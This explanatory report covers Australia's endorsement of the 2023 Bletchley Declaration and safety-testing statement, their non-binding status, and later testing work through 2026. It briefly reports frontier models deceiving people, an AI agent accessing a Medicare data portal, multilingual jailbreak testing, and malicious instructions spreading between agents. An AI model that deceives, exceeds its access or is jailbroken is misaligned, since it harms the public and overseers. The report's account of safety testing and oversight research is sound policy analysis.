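# Australia's signature of the Bletchley Declaration at the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit

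## The summit, the Australian delegation and the status of the declaration

The British government hosted the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, at Bletchley Park, near Milton Keynes, on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, Australia, 27 other countries and the European Union agreed on a short text, the Bletchley Declaration. On the second day, a smaller group that also included Australia backed a statement on testing the most capable AI models before and after release. Neither text is legally binding.

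About 150 people took part in the summit, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the confirmed attendees, including 27 governments besides the host, developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent, and a few dozen universities and civil society groups. Some lawmakers in Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's party objected to inviting China, according to a Reuters report in the Oman Observer, *At UK's AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing* (2023). Sunak replied that any effort on AI safety had to include the leading players in AI.

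The summit's subject was frontier AI. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) uses the term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models", and for narrower systems with comparably harmful abilities. It sets no threshold for computing power or test scores. The glossary in the UK Government's introduction for participants, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), places frontier AI at the cutting edge of the technology, which suggests that "today's" refers to the best models at any given time. If it instead meant those of November 2023, a great many ordinary models would now qualify.

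The UK hosts focused on two dangers. One was misuse, for example by someone who uses a model to help plan a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control over advanced systems that people meant to align with their intentions. The UK accepted that AI also brings misinformation, discrimination and mass automation, but thought existing international processes and each country's domestic policy could deal with them better.

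The summit discussions did not follow that division completely. One of the eight roundtables on the first day covered the effects of frontier AI on society. Its summary, in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), describes known models as an existential threat to democracy, human rights and equality. The roundtable on loss of control concluded that the models of the time posed no existential risk, but that nobody had enough evidence to rule one out for future systems.

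### Australian policy before the summit

Australia came to Bletchley with no dedicated AI law and no settled plan for one. It had eight voluntary principles, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019), and a Responsible AI Network, run through the national science agency CSIRO, to help organisations apply them. General law still covered AI, as a spokesperson for the industry minister told Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, in 2023, citing copyright, privacy and consumer protection law.

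On 1 June 2023 the government opened a consultation called *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2023) invited views on voluntary tools, enforceable rules or a mix of both, and moved the closing date from 26 July to 4 August. It received more than 500 submissions. About a fifth were from people writing in a personal capacity, the largest single group, according to the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024). Submitters broadly agreed that voluntary commitments by companies were not enough where a system could cause harm. Industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new ones.

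The discussion paper behind this consultation tied risk to how AI is used, whereas the British hosts tied it to what a model can do, whoever uses it and for whatever purpose. The paper proposed to call AI high-risk where its impacts were "systemic, irreversible or perpetual", and gave two examples, surgical robots and self-driving cars. Some submitters raised frontier models, and many raised national security, which the paper had left out of scope. Still, the policy that Husic took to Britain was mostly not about frontier models, the summit's subject.

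### The delegation and its reasons

Ed Husic, Minister for Industry and Science, and Richard Marles, Deputy Prime Minister and Minister for Defence, represented Australia. According to Riley's article *The AI enigma* for the technology news site InnovationAus, Husic was to brief the summit on Wednesday 1 November about Australia's progress towards AI regulation. Marles was to stand in for Prime Minister Anthony Albanese at the leaders' session on Thursday.

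Other accounts also indicate that Marles took part. The National (2023) listed Australia among the few governments in Sunak's first session on Thursday, which covered international priorities for AI over the next five years, and Marles appears in the leaders' group photograph. He presumably joined the testing statement for Australia, since it came out of that day's meeting of "world leaders" and companies.

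Husic's second day is harder to trace. The programme, the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists a meeting of ministers under the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, in parallel with Sunak's small group. One would expect an industry minister to attend Donelan's meeting. But the published notes of the day's roundtables, the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), name only the chairs, and no Australian chaired a roundtable on either day.

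Before leaving, Husic told Riley that he wanted to "swap notes" with other governments and see what regulatory directions emerged. His rule was to harmonise with other countries where possible and localise where necessary, which makes sense for a country that builds foreign models into its own products. In his Australian Government press release, *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit*, he first listed the benefits of AI (productivity, bushfire prediction, earlier diagnosis), then argued for acting early so that safety and ethics would be "in-built" and "not a bolt-on feature down the track".

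Husic went further on radio, saying in the Australian Government's *Interview with Sabra Lane, ABC AM* that the days of self-regulation for technology were over and that the summit confirmed it. Lane said the document had no policy goals and asked whether Australians would see laws within six months. Husic hoped to finish the work "in the very near future" but gave no date. He said the government would examine local safety testing. In a statement for the UK Government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Marles similarly said that voluntary commitments were good but would mean little without more accountability.

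Both ministers explained the summit to Australians largely in terms of more immediate and familiar harms than those the UK had chosen to focus on. At their joint appearance, the Australian Government's *Press conference, AI Safety Summit, London* (2023), Marles acknowledged long-term existential risk, then turned to privacy breaches and more sophisticated phishing. Husic recalled that people in the Australian consultations had asked for a "handbrake" on systems that work against human interests, but he focused on biased data, the effect on jobs, and decisions about who gets health insurance. He told reporters that he was worried about AI-generated disinformation, which the declaration also covers, rather than robots taking over. His emphasis suggests that the government saw Bletchley more as support for its existing regulatory work than as a new programme on frontier AI.

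### What Australia joined, and what "signed" means

At the summit, Australia endorsed the declaration, a statement on safety testing, and a plan for a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The testing statement, published as the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), was the British chair's record of what ten countries, the EU and ten companies had recognised. China was not among those countries. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was to lead the scientific report. According to the UK Government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), his team would summarise existing research without making policy recommendations, advised by a panel of country representatives. Bronwyn Fox, CSIRO's chief scientist, represented Australia on the panel. In the same week, Australia also joined the US-led Declaration on Responsible Military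 Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is a separate text on the conduct of armed forces, according to *Australia joins US-led push for military AI norms*.

Australian ministers and officials consistently described the declaration as something Australia "signed". The Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote that representatives of 28 countries and the EU had signed it, and Reuters reported that China's vice-minister, Wu Zhaohui, signed on the Wednesday. The published text, however, has no signature block and ends with a list under the words "The countries represented were". British usage was also loose. The UK Government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) uses both "agree" and "endorsing", while Donelan spoke of an agreement "signed by attendees". New Zealand joined through a one-line addition to the web page dated 23 October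 2024, almost a year after the summit. In practice, a government signed by letting the host list it as a supporter of the text.

Sources also differ on the date of the agreement. The UK dates it to Wednesday 1 November, but *Australia signs Bletchley Declaration* (Nurse and Trinh, 2023), a note for the law firm Colin Biggers & Paisley, gives 3 November, after the summit had closed. The likeliest explanation is the time difference. Canberra is eleven hours ahead of London in November, so an afternoon in England is already the next day in Australia. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' notice, *Australia signs international declaration on AI safety* (2023), is dated Friday 3 November, and so is the transcript of the ministers' press conference, which InnovationAus placed on the summit's second day. The agreement was probably made on 1 November and announced on 3 November, Canberra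 time.

The declaration's legal standing depends on what the participants intended. The Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT) defines a treaty as a written international agreement that creates rights and obligations under international law. DFAT's *Australia's practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments* describes a less-than-treaty instrument as a text that embodies a political commitment and creates no legal rights or obligations by itself. This category includes memoranda of understanding and joint communiqués, and a political declaration like Bletchley fits the same description.

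Australian officials reserve "agree" and "shall" for treaties, and use "decide" and "will" in non-binding texts. By that convention, "agreed", the British government's preferred word for what happened at Bletchley, is treaty language. "Signed" does not imply a treaty, because DFAT prescribes "Signed at" as the closing formula for instruments below treaty status, whereas treaties end with "Done at". The declaration mostly uses the verbs "affirm", "resolve", "recognise" and "encourage", none of which suggests an intention to be bound.

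A treaty requires much more procedure than a declaration like this one. According to DFAT's *Australia's treaty-making process*, the lead minister first needs a mandate to negotiate, normally from the foreign minister. Once the text is final, the Federal Executive Council must approve signature, and departments should allow about eight weeks for this. After signature, the government tables the treaty in both houses of Parliament for 15 or 20 joint sitting days. Parliament's Joint Standing Committee on Treaties examines it in that time and recommends whether Australia should take binding action, which in practice takes four to six months. Parliament must also pass any law the treaty requires before the treaty enters into force.

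The Bletchley Declaration is a political declaration, so Australia could join without a vote or tabling in Parliament and without an implementing law. The text sets no penalty for governments that ignore it and creates no tribunal to hear complaints. The government could therefore join during the two-day summit and later do little about the declaration without breaking any law, though it would still face political pressure. Nurse and Trinh accepted that the declaration did not bind Australia but read its language on domestic policy as a signal of potentially broad legal change.

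### First reactions in Australia

In the following days the Australian Science Media Centre gathered comments from nine academics, which Scimex published as *EXPERT REACTION* (2023). Most welcomed the declaration to some degree. Simon Lucey, who directed the Australian Institute for Machine Learning in Adelaide, saw it as a promising step towards an active Australian role in global AI policy, and as a reason to legislate and invest at home. Karin Verspoor of RMIT University supported it as a step towards standards, and wanted a system for reporting harm from deployed AI, like the one for medicines. Nataliya Ilyushina, also at RMIT, instead valued its language on inclusion and warned that heavy regulation could hold back small businesses.

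Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expected the declaration to have only a "modest impact". He thought President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October, two days before the summit opened, would matter far more. He also placed Australia "at the back of the pack", because the government had yet to answer hundreds of consultation submissions and was investing tens of millions of dollars while other countries were spending billions. Rebecca Johnson, a researcher in AI ethics at the University of Sydney, gave the order four stars out of five and the declaration two, because she found that the declaration focused on existential risk at the expense of present harms. Erica Mealy of the University of the Sunshine Coast objected to the declaration's reliance on codes of conduct, which in her view had already failed on data privacy.

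Some of the more favourable commentators still complained about missing detail. Paul Salmon, also at the Sunshine Coast, called the signing a watershed but asked how anyone would enforce the declaration or ensure that countries measured risk in the same way. Johanna Weaver, director of the Tech Policy Design Centre at the Australian National University, thought the declaration showed too little urgency and included no specific safeguards or timeline. She counted the announcement of Bengio's report and the testing statement, both from the second day, among the most significant results. In her reading, the statement committed Australia and the other governments to independent testing of frontier models but gave little detail on how they would do it.

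## What the two texts ask of Australia

Neither text gives Australia a precise task with a deadline. The declaration mostly records shared views and a general promise to cooperate on frontier AI. The testing statement is more practical, but it places the main responsibility on countries where companies develop frontier models, which did not include Australia.

### The declaration's verbs, from weakest to strongest

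Most of the declaration consists of opinions. In the UK Government's published text, the countries "affirm" something five times and "reaffirm" once. They affirm that AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible, and that problems such as bias and poor human oversight are urgent. They also affirm that developers of unusually powerful AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, including through testing. Australia took a position by joining these statements, but a government could agree with all of them without taking any action.

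The verb "recognise" is similarly weak. The countries recognise "a unique moment to act" but do not say what action to take. They use "encourage" once, to encourage "all relevant actors", in practice mainly developers, to be open about how they plan to measure, monitor and reduce harmful capabilities. That sentence does not oblige Australia to press a company that does not disclose its plans.

The strongest verb is "resolve", which appears four times. The countries resolve to work together through existing international forums, to intensify their cooperation on frontier risks, to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, and to continue that research and a global dialogue. All four promises concern cooperation or science, and Australia could keep them by sending officials to meetings and supporting some research, without changing any domestic rules.

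The passage most relevant to domestic policy says "our agenda for addressing frontier AI risk will focus on" two items, and uses none of these verbs. The first is to identify risks of shared concern, build a shared scientific understanding of them, and keep that understanding up to date as capabilities grow. The second is "building respective risk-based policies across our countries", where "respective" means that each government writes its own. The countries say these policies include more transparency from private developers, appropriate evaluation metrics (ways of scoring what a model can do), tools for safety testing, and public sector capability and research.

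The policies are supposed to ensure safety "in light of such risks", meaning the risks of frontier AI. Australia's 2023 discussion paper instead tied risk to how people use AI. A law on surgical robots or biased insurance decisions would fit the declaration's general concern with fairness and safety, but it would do little for the second agenda item unless it also covered the most capable general-purpose models.

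### The qualifiers and the innovation clause

The declaration contains "as appropriate" three times, "where appropriate" twice, and "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks" twice. Each government judges for itself what is appropriate, so the position of these phrases shows where the countries wanted discretion. On frontier risks, they resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", which makes only the commitment to act conditional.

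The agenda follows the same pattern. Under the item on policy, countries will collaborate "as appropriate" and their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances". The item on shared science has no such qualifiers. Australia therefore made a somewhat firmer promise to help study frontier AI than to regulate it, probably because China, the United States and the European Union all had to accept the text.

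The sentence on innovation is worded even more softly. The countries recognise that they "should consider the importance of" an approach to regulation that is "pro-innovation and proportionate", maximises the benefits of AI and takes its risks into account. They add that this "could include" sorting AI into classes of risk, where appropriate. A minister could cite this passage to support either a law for high-risk AI or reliance on existing law. According to the Australian Government transcript of his London press conference, Husic told reporters that regulation does not stop a country from innovating and that "we can do both".

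### The testing statement

The second text came out of a session Sunak held on 2 November with a smaller group of governments and companies. The governments were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, together with the European Union. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The UK Government's PDF version is headed "Statement by the Chair", whereas the declaration uses "we" for all the countries.

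According to the version on the UK Government website, the participants acknowledged that someone must rigorously assess the risks of new models both before and after deployment. The tests should look for capabilities that threaten national security or public safety, or that could cause significant harm to society. Developers have a responsibility to design and carry out safety tests, and governments have a role in seeing that outsiders test the models too. The governments then set out several plans:

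- They plan to invest in their own ability to test models and study AI safety, "depending on their circumstances".
- They "will plan to" share test results with other countries where the model will be deployed, if they can do so "safely, securely and appropriately".
- They will plan to explore staff exchanges and secondments, and to develop arrangements for joint research.
- They will plan to work towards common testing methods and, in due course, shared standards.

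Read literally, "will plan to" commits a government to making a plan but not to carrying it out. The investment item is slightly more direct, because in it the governments "plan" to invest.

British accounts made the outcome sound firmer than the statement did. The chair's summary, also from the UK Government, records that countries "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. The statement only gives governments a role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", and a private laboratory could carry out those evaluations. A week later, the British technology department told MPs of a "joint agreement" to test frontier models (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023), but it wrote only of a "shared ambition" on public investment.

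The Australian Government described its part more cautiously. Its press release on the signing said Australia had "recognised the importance of collaborating on testing". The release promised to share expertise with the new British AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) but did not mention any plan to build Australian testing capability. Singapore was quicker to make a practical arrangement. Its minister, Josephine Teo, announced in the UK Government press release on the testing plan a direct partnership between a Singaporean agency and the British institute to build tools for evaluating frontier models.

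The chair's summary also lists bolder ideas that participants raised and left for later summits. One was to presume that a model is dangerous until its developer proves otherwise, and another was to let governments test models early in training. Multiple participants thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Australia did not sign up to any of these ideas at Bletchley.

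### Developer countries and deployer countries

The most important words for Australia in the testing statement are "within their countries". Governments recognise a growing role, in line with local law, in seeing that frontier models "developed within their countries" are externally evaluated. The statement gives no matching role to a country where people only use such models. Its government keeps its existing responsibilities under a "without prejudice" clause and may receive other countries' results.

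In 2023 Australia was almost certainly in the second position. None of the ten companies in the session was Australian. CSIRO's *AI foundation models report* cites a German count from that year of 125 foundation models, a broader category that includes many systems well short of the frontier. The United States accounted for 73 per cent and China for 15 per cent, leaving about 15 models for all other countries combined. *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant 2026), a report for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, found that still only the United States and China develop frontier AI. Merchant considered it unrealistic for Australia to join them because it lacks the necessary concentration of computing power, talent and capital.

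Read literally, the statement's central responsibility required nothing of Australia in 2023, because there was no Australian frontier model to evaluate. But the plan to invest in testing capability has no "within their countries" limit, so it applies to Australia as much as to the United States, subject to each country's circumstances.

This division could become harder to apply. According to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026), the government's cyber chief has been pushing Anthropic and OpenAI to train frontier models in Australia. If an American company trained its next model in an Australian data centre, it is unclear whether the model would count as "developed within" Australia, because the statement doesn't specify whether the phrase refers to where the company is based or where its computers are. Merchant supports hosting such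 training, but notes that Washington would need confidence that the host would not use its jurisdiction against US interests. Washington might see an Australian demand to test the model first as such a use.

### Worked example: a US model that Australians will use

Suppose a company in California finishes a new frontier model and plans to sell access in Australia. Under the testing statement, the company should first test the model itself and fix any problems it finds. The US government should make sure that someone outside the company also evaluates it before and after release. Australia has no role in arranging that evaluation, although the US government may work with other governments "as appropriate".

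The US government decides who learns the results. Australia should be told, because the model "will be deployed" there, and the future tense suggests that this should happen before release. But the US government can withhold anything it considers unsafe, insecure or inappropriate to share. The statement sets no deadline or minimum content for any report, and it does not give Australia access to the model itself.

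If nobody tells Australia anything, it can still ask the company or the British institute. Once the model is on sale, Australian officials can buy access and run their own tests, though they will learn less without the developer's help. The "without prejudice" clause preserves whatever powers Australia has to protect its citizens, so the statement does not stop the government from using its own law to set conditions on foreign models. The government may also give itself new powers, as it proposed to do in November 2026 after an AI agent accessed a Medicare data portal, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. But it cannot claim that the United States has broken a binding promise.

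The US side has worked partly as the statement envisaged. By May 2026 the US government had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But the press article *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* describes the review process that President Trump ordered in June as voluntary. Under that process, companies would share models 30 days before release. In August, TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported that the review would cover only closed models, whose developers keep control of them. If the Californian company released its model for anyone to download, Australians could use it without any US review.

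Sharing with allies proved easy to disrupt. In September 2026 Anthropic did not submit its latest model to the British institute, and *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described British fears that only the US would conduct such reviews. The White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An official said Washington wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. By 11 October the administration had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

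This dispute concerned Britain, but Australia also stood to lose from it. The two countries have agreed to exchange information on AI capabilities, risks and testing practice, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Britain can share little about a model it has not seen.

Australia has a more direct arrangement with one developer, Anthropic, which announced that it would share findings with the Australian AI Safety Institute (Anthropic, 2026). The memorandum behind this arrangement also provides for technical exchanges, but it is "not intended to have legal effect" (Australian Government, 2026). Toby Walsh, who had expected little from Bletchley, also objected in the Shepparton News that Australia needs to know that the models of Google, OpenAI and everybody else are safe too.

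The statement has a larger gap where a company does not release the model in Australia. The plan to share results covers countries where the model "will be deployed", so it would not cover Australia, even though a hostile group that obtained the model could use it to attack Australian networks. Stan quotes Anthropic's announcement that Mythos 5.1, the model it kept from the British, was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Merchant describes an earlier case, in June 2026, when a US directive suspended access to two older Anthropic models for all foreign nationals. The US government lifted the directive after three weeks, according to iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models*.

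### Can Australia break promises this loose?

A sceptic would say that Australia cannot clearly breach either text. A government cannot violate its own recognition that something is important, and it can always say that a step was not yet appropriate. The US request in September 2026 supports this view. It kept new models from testers in the UK, the ally that had hosted the summit, but it arguably fitted the letter of the testing statement, which gives a government the leading role for models developed in its own country and lets it weigh security before it shares. If the request was not a clear breach, it is hard to imagine what Australia could do that would be.

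The commitments are worded too loosely for Australia to clearly break them, but it is still possible to check whether Australia has a public body that can test frontier models, a budget for this work, a staff exchange or a published testing method. The phrase "depending on their circumstances" could reasonably excuse a poor country that invests nothing, but it would be a weak excuse for a rich one like Australia.

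The main difficulty is that the testing statement sets no deadline for Australia. Its only dated target is Britain's, which is to have its evaluation process ready for the next generation of models, including those due in 2024. Anyone who says Australia acted too late must find a deadline elsewhere, for instance by comparing it with the other governments in the session. Such a comparison cannot prove a breach, but it is a fair way to judge whether Australia took the plans seriously.

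Some of the commitments leave enough evidence for an outsider to check:

- **Public testing capability (both texts).** Australia should have a public body with the staff, money and access to evaluate frontier models. This is the clearest test of all.
- **Testing tools and metrics (declaration).** Australian agencies should have produced or adopted methods for measuring dangerous capabilities.
- **A risk-based policy for frontier AI (declaration).** There should be an Australian policy that covers the most capable models and makes their developers more transparent. Rules for particular uses of AI would only partly meet this.
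- **Shared science (declaration).** Australians should be contributing to international research on frontier risks, including Bengio's report.
- **Common methods and staff exchanges (testing statement).** Joint tests, published methods or secondments would count. For secondments, the governments planned only to "explore arrangements", so even a failed attempt would meet the wording.
- **Shared results (testing statement).** Australia should have arrangements to receive other governments' findings and to pass on its own. Outsiders can check that the arrangements exist, but probably not what passes through them, because much of it will be confidential.

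## From the testing statement to an Australian testing body

Australia joined shared scientific work fairly quickly but was much slower to invest in testing. It had an expert on the panel for Bengio's report from the start, and it joined other governments' tests before it had its own testing body. The government announced that body, the Australian AI Safety Institute (AISI), on 25 November 2025, two years after Bletchley.

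### The scientific report

Bronwyn Fox held Australia's seat on the advisory panel for the first two editions. The interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), lists her under CSIRO, and the first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), lists her under the University of New South Wales. Liming Zhu, a research director at CSIRO's digital research arm, Data61, succeeded her for the 2026 edition, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). Four Australian organisations also contributed to that edition: the Gradient Institute, a research non-profit; Harmony Intelligence, a start-up that tests models; Good Ancestors, a charity that campaigns on AI safety; and Old Ways New, a consultancy.

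A panel seat carries limited influence. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members, who gave "technical feedback only", according to Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Still, Australia did what it had agreed to do, and its ministers have used the report. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, cited its evidence of deception by frontier models in his July 2026 speech, *AI Safety Forum*, when he explained why the AISI was supporting research on human oversight.

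### A network seat without an institute

At the next summit, held in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, Australia agreed to the Seoul Declaration, a ministerial statement, and a Statement of Intent on cooperation in AI safety science (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). The declaration came from the same ten countries that had backed the testing statement at Bletchley, plus the EU. Several of them planned to work through an international network of safety institutes. Australia had no institute, so it became a founding member of the International Network on the basis that the industry department would coordinate its part.

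The network had published three joint tests by November 2026, covering how countries test general-purpose models, how models behave in different languages, and the risks from AI agents. Australia's AI Safety Institute lists Australian contributions on all three subjects.

The language test gives the best view of Australia's part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) examines whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages, and whether a second AI model can mark the answers reliably. The test used up to 699 prompts per language in five categories: privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime, and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model out of its safety rules). The participants translated the prompts into nine languages, from French to Telugu, producing more than 6,000 new prompts in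 total. Singapore's institute ran them on two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model marked each answer as acceptable or not, and human annotators then checked the marks. Where the annotators disagreed with the model, their verdict counted.

Australia also ran the Mandarin prompts itself, using the same test settings in a slightly different computing environment to see whether the environment affected the results. For this exercise, the government drew on Data61, the Gradient Institute, Harmony Intelligence, Mileva Security Labs and the University of New South Wales's AI Institute, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

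On average, annotators accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Vij and colleagues did not disclose which model was which. Results in other languages were generally within 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. Jailbreaking was the weakest area, with only about half the answers acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one model. The AI judge's verdicts differed from the humans' on 10.6 per cent of Mandarin answers and 18.9 per cent of Japanese ones, often because it had accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then supplied the harmful content.

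These figures come from a single run per language with few annotators, and neither model was at the frontier by the time the results appeared. The organisers said the exercise was mainly about method. It is therefore good evidence that Australia worked on common testing methods, but it provides little evidence about whether Australia could test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

The third exercise was closer to that goal. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led one strand, which had 158 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the other, which covered cyber attacks. Australia took part, but the countries that ran their own variations in the fraud and leakage strand were France and South Korea.

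Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied who did what in all three exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. They distinguish between designing a test and controlling the computers, money and model access needed to run it. They call running tests that others wrote "execution without design", which seems a fair description of Australia's Mandarin run.

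### Why the institute took two years

Ministers gave little public explanation for the wait. In November 2023, Sabra Lane asked Husic why Australia was taking so long to act on AI. He said that Britain and the United States were setting up institutes while Australia had its Responsible AI Network, according to the Australian Government transcript. The network's role was quite different from testing frontier models.

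Calls for an institute grew during a Senate inquiry in 2024. Microsoft's Lee Hickin and Harmony Intelligence's Soroush Pour argued for one, and more than 40 Australian experts made a joint submission, according to Australians for AI Safety's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*. Pour's company tests models, so it had a commercial interest. David Pocock, an independent senator, heard what Canada and Britain were spending and said it seemed "very doable". He was concerned that Husic was creating temporary expert groups instead of a lasting institution. Pocock recommended an institute, but neither major party took a position, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election*.

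In March 2025, Australian experts repeated the call in an open letter. The next month, The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025) described Australia as the only signatory yet to meet its commitments under the Seoul Declaration. That description was probably too strong. The declaration supports participants' efforts to "create or expand" safety institutes, research programmes or other relevant institutions, which is weaker than a promise to found an institute. Germany and Italy also signed it, and neither took part in the language or agent tests under its own name.

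Australia acted later than most of the governments behind the testing statement. Britain and the United States announced their institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. Japan launched one in February 2024, Singapore designated one in May, and Canada and South Korea followed in November. France set up its own body in early 2025. Australia announced its own about a year after Canada's launch.

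The campaign continued until the announcement. In August 2025 the charity Good Ancestors complained in *Horizon 2* (2025) that Australia had taken "few tangible steps" on AI risk since Bletchley. More than 93 per cent of the 64 experts it had surveyed considered Australian measures against loss of control inadequate. An advocacy group's survey is weak evidence of what experts in general think, but the result is lopsided. In November the independent MP Kate Chaney (2025) called an institute a "no-regret" first step.

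The delay was probably because the government worked on mandatory guardrails first. According to ABC News (2026), the institute came after ministers had decided against a single AI Act and a central regulator. *AI on a budget*, Dudley-Nicholson's report for the news agency AAP, describes the institute as the replacement for an advisory body that was expected to develop the guardrails. An institute was also politically easier. The Strategist had noted that American technology companies were already lobbying President Trump against Australia's proposed AI rules, and that an institute would avoid this conflict.

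Husic, who was the responsible minister for the first 18 months after Bletchley, came to think the government had waited too long. In July 2026, after he had left the ministry, he told Sky News that "we just let 12 months waltz right on past us", the Shepparton News reported.

### A branch of the industry department

The AISI's three goals are to analyse and test new AI models and applications, to help regulators and agencies respond to AI risks and harms, and to shape AI development and international governance in Australia's interests. It is a branch of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources and has four teams, according to a February 2026 brief published with the department's *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025). One team tracks emerging risks, one carries out technical evaluations, one advises agencies and works with outside experts, and one handles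 relations with regulators.

In the same brief, the department told ministers that the institute "has no statutory powers" and is not a compliance or enforcement body. Ayres and Charlton (2025) had sounded stronger in the public announcement, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, which promised that the institute would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". In practice, the institute can ask a company for access to a model but cannot demand it. Enforcement remains with other bodies, which may in future include the AI safety regulator announced in November 2026 (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards*, 2026).

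The department planned to have in-house testing of frontier AI working by 30 April 2026. In May a spokesperson said only that the institute would be "operational soon", and on 25 May the department still described it as "currently being established". In July Charlton said the institute was testing frontier models "with technical partners" and had begun doing so in its first month of operations. The formal opening was therefore probably delayed by at least a few weeks. It's less clear whether the in-house testing was ready on time, because staff could have started before the opening, and testing with partners may depend on someone else's equipment.

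Kate Conroy, a philosopher, started as general manager in May. According to Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government's AI Safety Institute* (2026), she had worked on AI risk for the Queensland government and on the ethics of military AI, and she kept her role as head of responsible AI at the Royal Australian Air Force. Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland had told Information Age that the job needed someone focused on frontier AI, with "credibility in Silicon Valley". Conroy's background is closer to the ethics and governance of AI in use.

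Other appointments partly fill that gap. Charlton said the team included people who had worked at the British institute and Google DeepMind. Paul Salmon, one of the academics who commented on the declaration in 2023, joined in July to lead research on safety science.

### Agreements with other institutes and companies

Australia's agreement with Canada, which the government published on 5 March 2026, is the more detailed of its two agreements with foreign institutes. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) covers information sharing, joint research on testing methods and staff exchanges. The two sides were to produce a workplan within 180 days, by about early September. The memorandum doesn't authorise them to share classified information, provides no money and creates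 no legal obligations.

The British agreement followed on 25 May. It provides for joint research and support for the International Network as well as information exchange, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety* (2026). It matters more than the first agreement for access to frontier knowledge, since Britain has by far the largest and most experienced of the partner institutes. At least on paper, the two agreements provide much of the joint research, common methods and staff exchanges proposed in the testing statement.

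Australia's AI Safety Institute also refers to memorandums with "frontier AI labs" in the plural. Anthropic's memorandum, like the Canadian agreement, is not legally binding, so the company could stop cooperating after an unwelcome result.

### What the institute has tested and published

By December 2026 the AISI had produced little public output. In his July speech Charlton described two research projects but did not name the models under test or give any results. The first project, with the Gradient Institute, is about what happens when many AI agents interact. A false output or a malicious instruction from one agent could spread through the others, even if every company involved had followed the rules. The second, which CSIRO leads with support from the AISI and British partners, is about how people can oversee and check highly capable systems at scale. Charlton expected results from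 it later in 2026.

The AISI appears not to have published an evaluation of any named frontier model. According to ABC News, Britain's institute was among the first organisations to publish an evaluation of Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release as too dangerous. The comparison is a bit unfair because the AISI is only a few months old, and some results may be confidential for good reasons. But outsiders can't yet tell how well the AISI tests models, or whether its findings have changed any decision.

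### The budget dispute

The government gave the institute about A$29.9 million over four years, of which only A$3.5 million was for 2025–26. The department's February brief puts the total at A$29.8 million, plus A$7.9 million in ongoing funding from 2029–30. The table compares the institute's average annual funding with figures for Britain and Canada from Dudley-Nicholson, and for Singapore from Weatherall's *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (2026).

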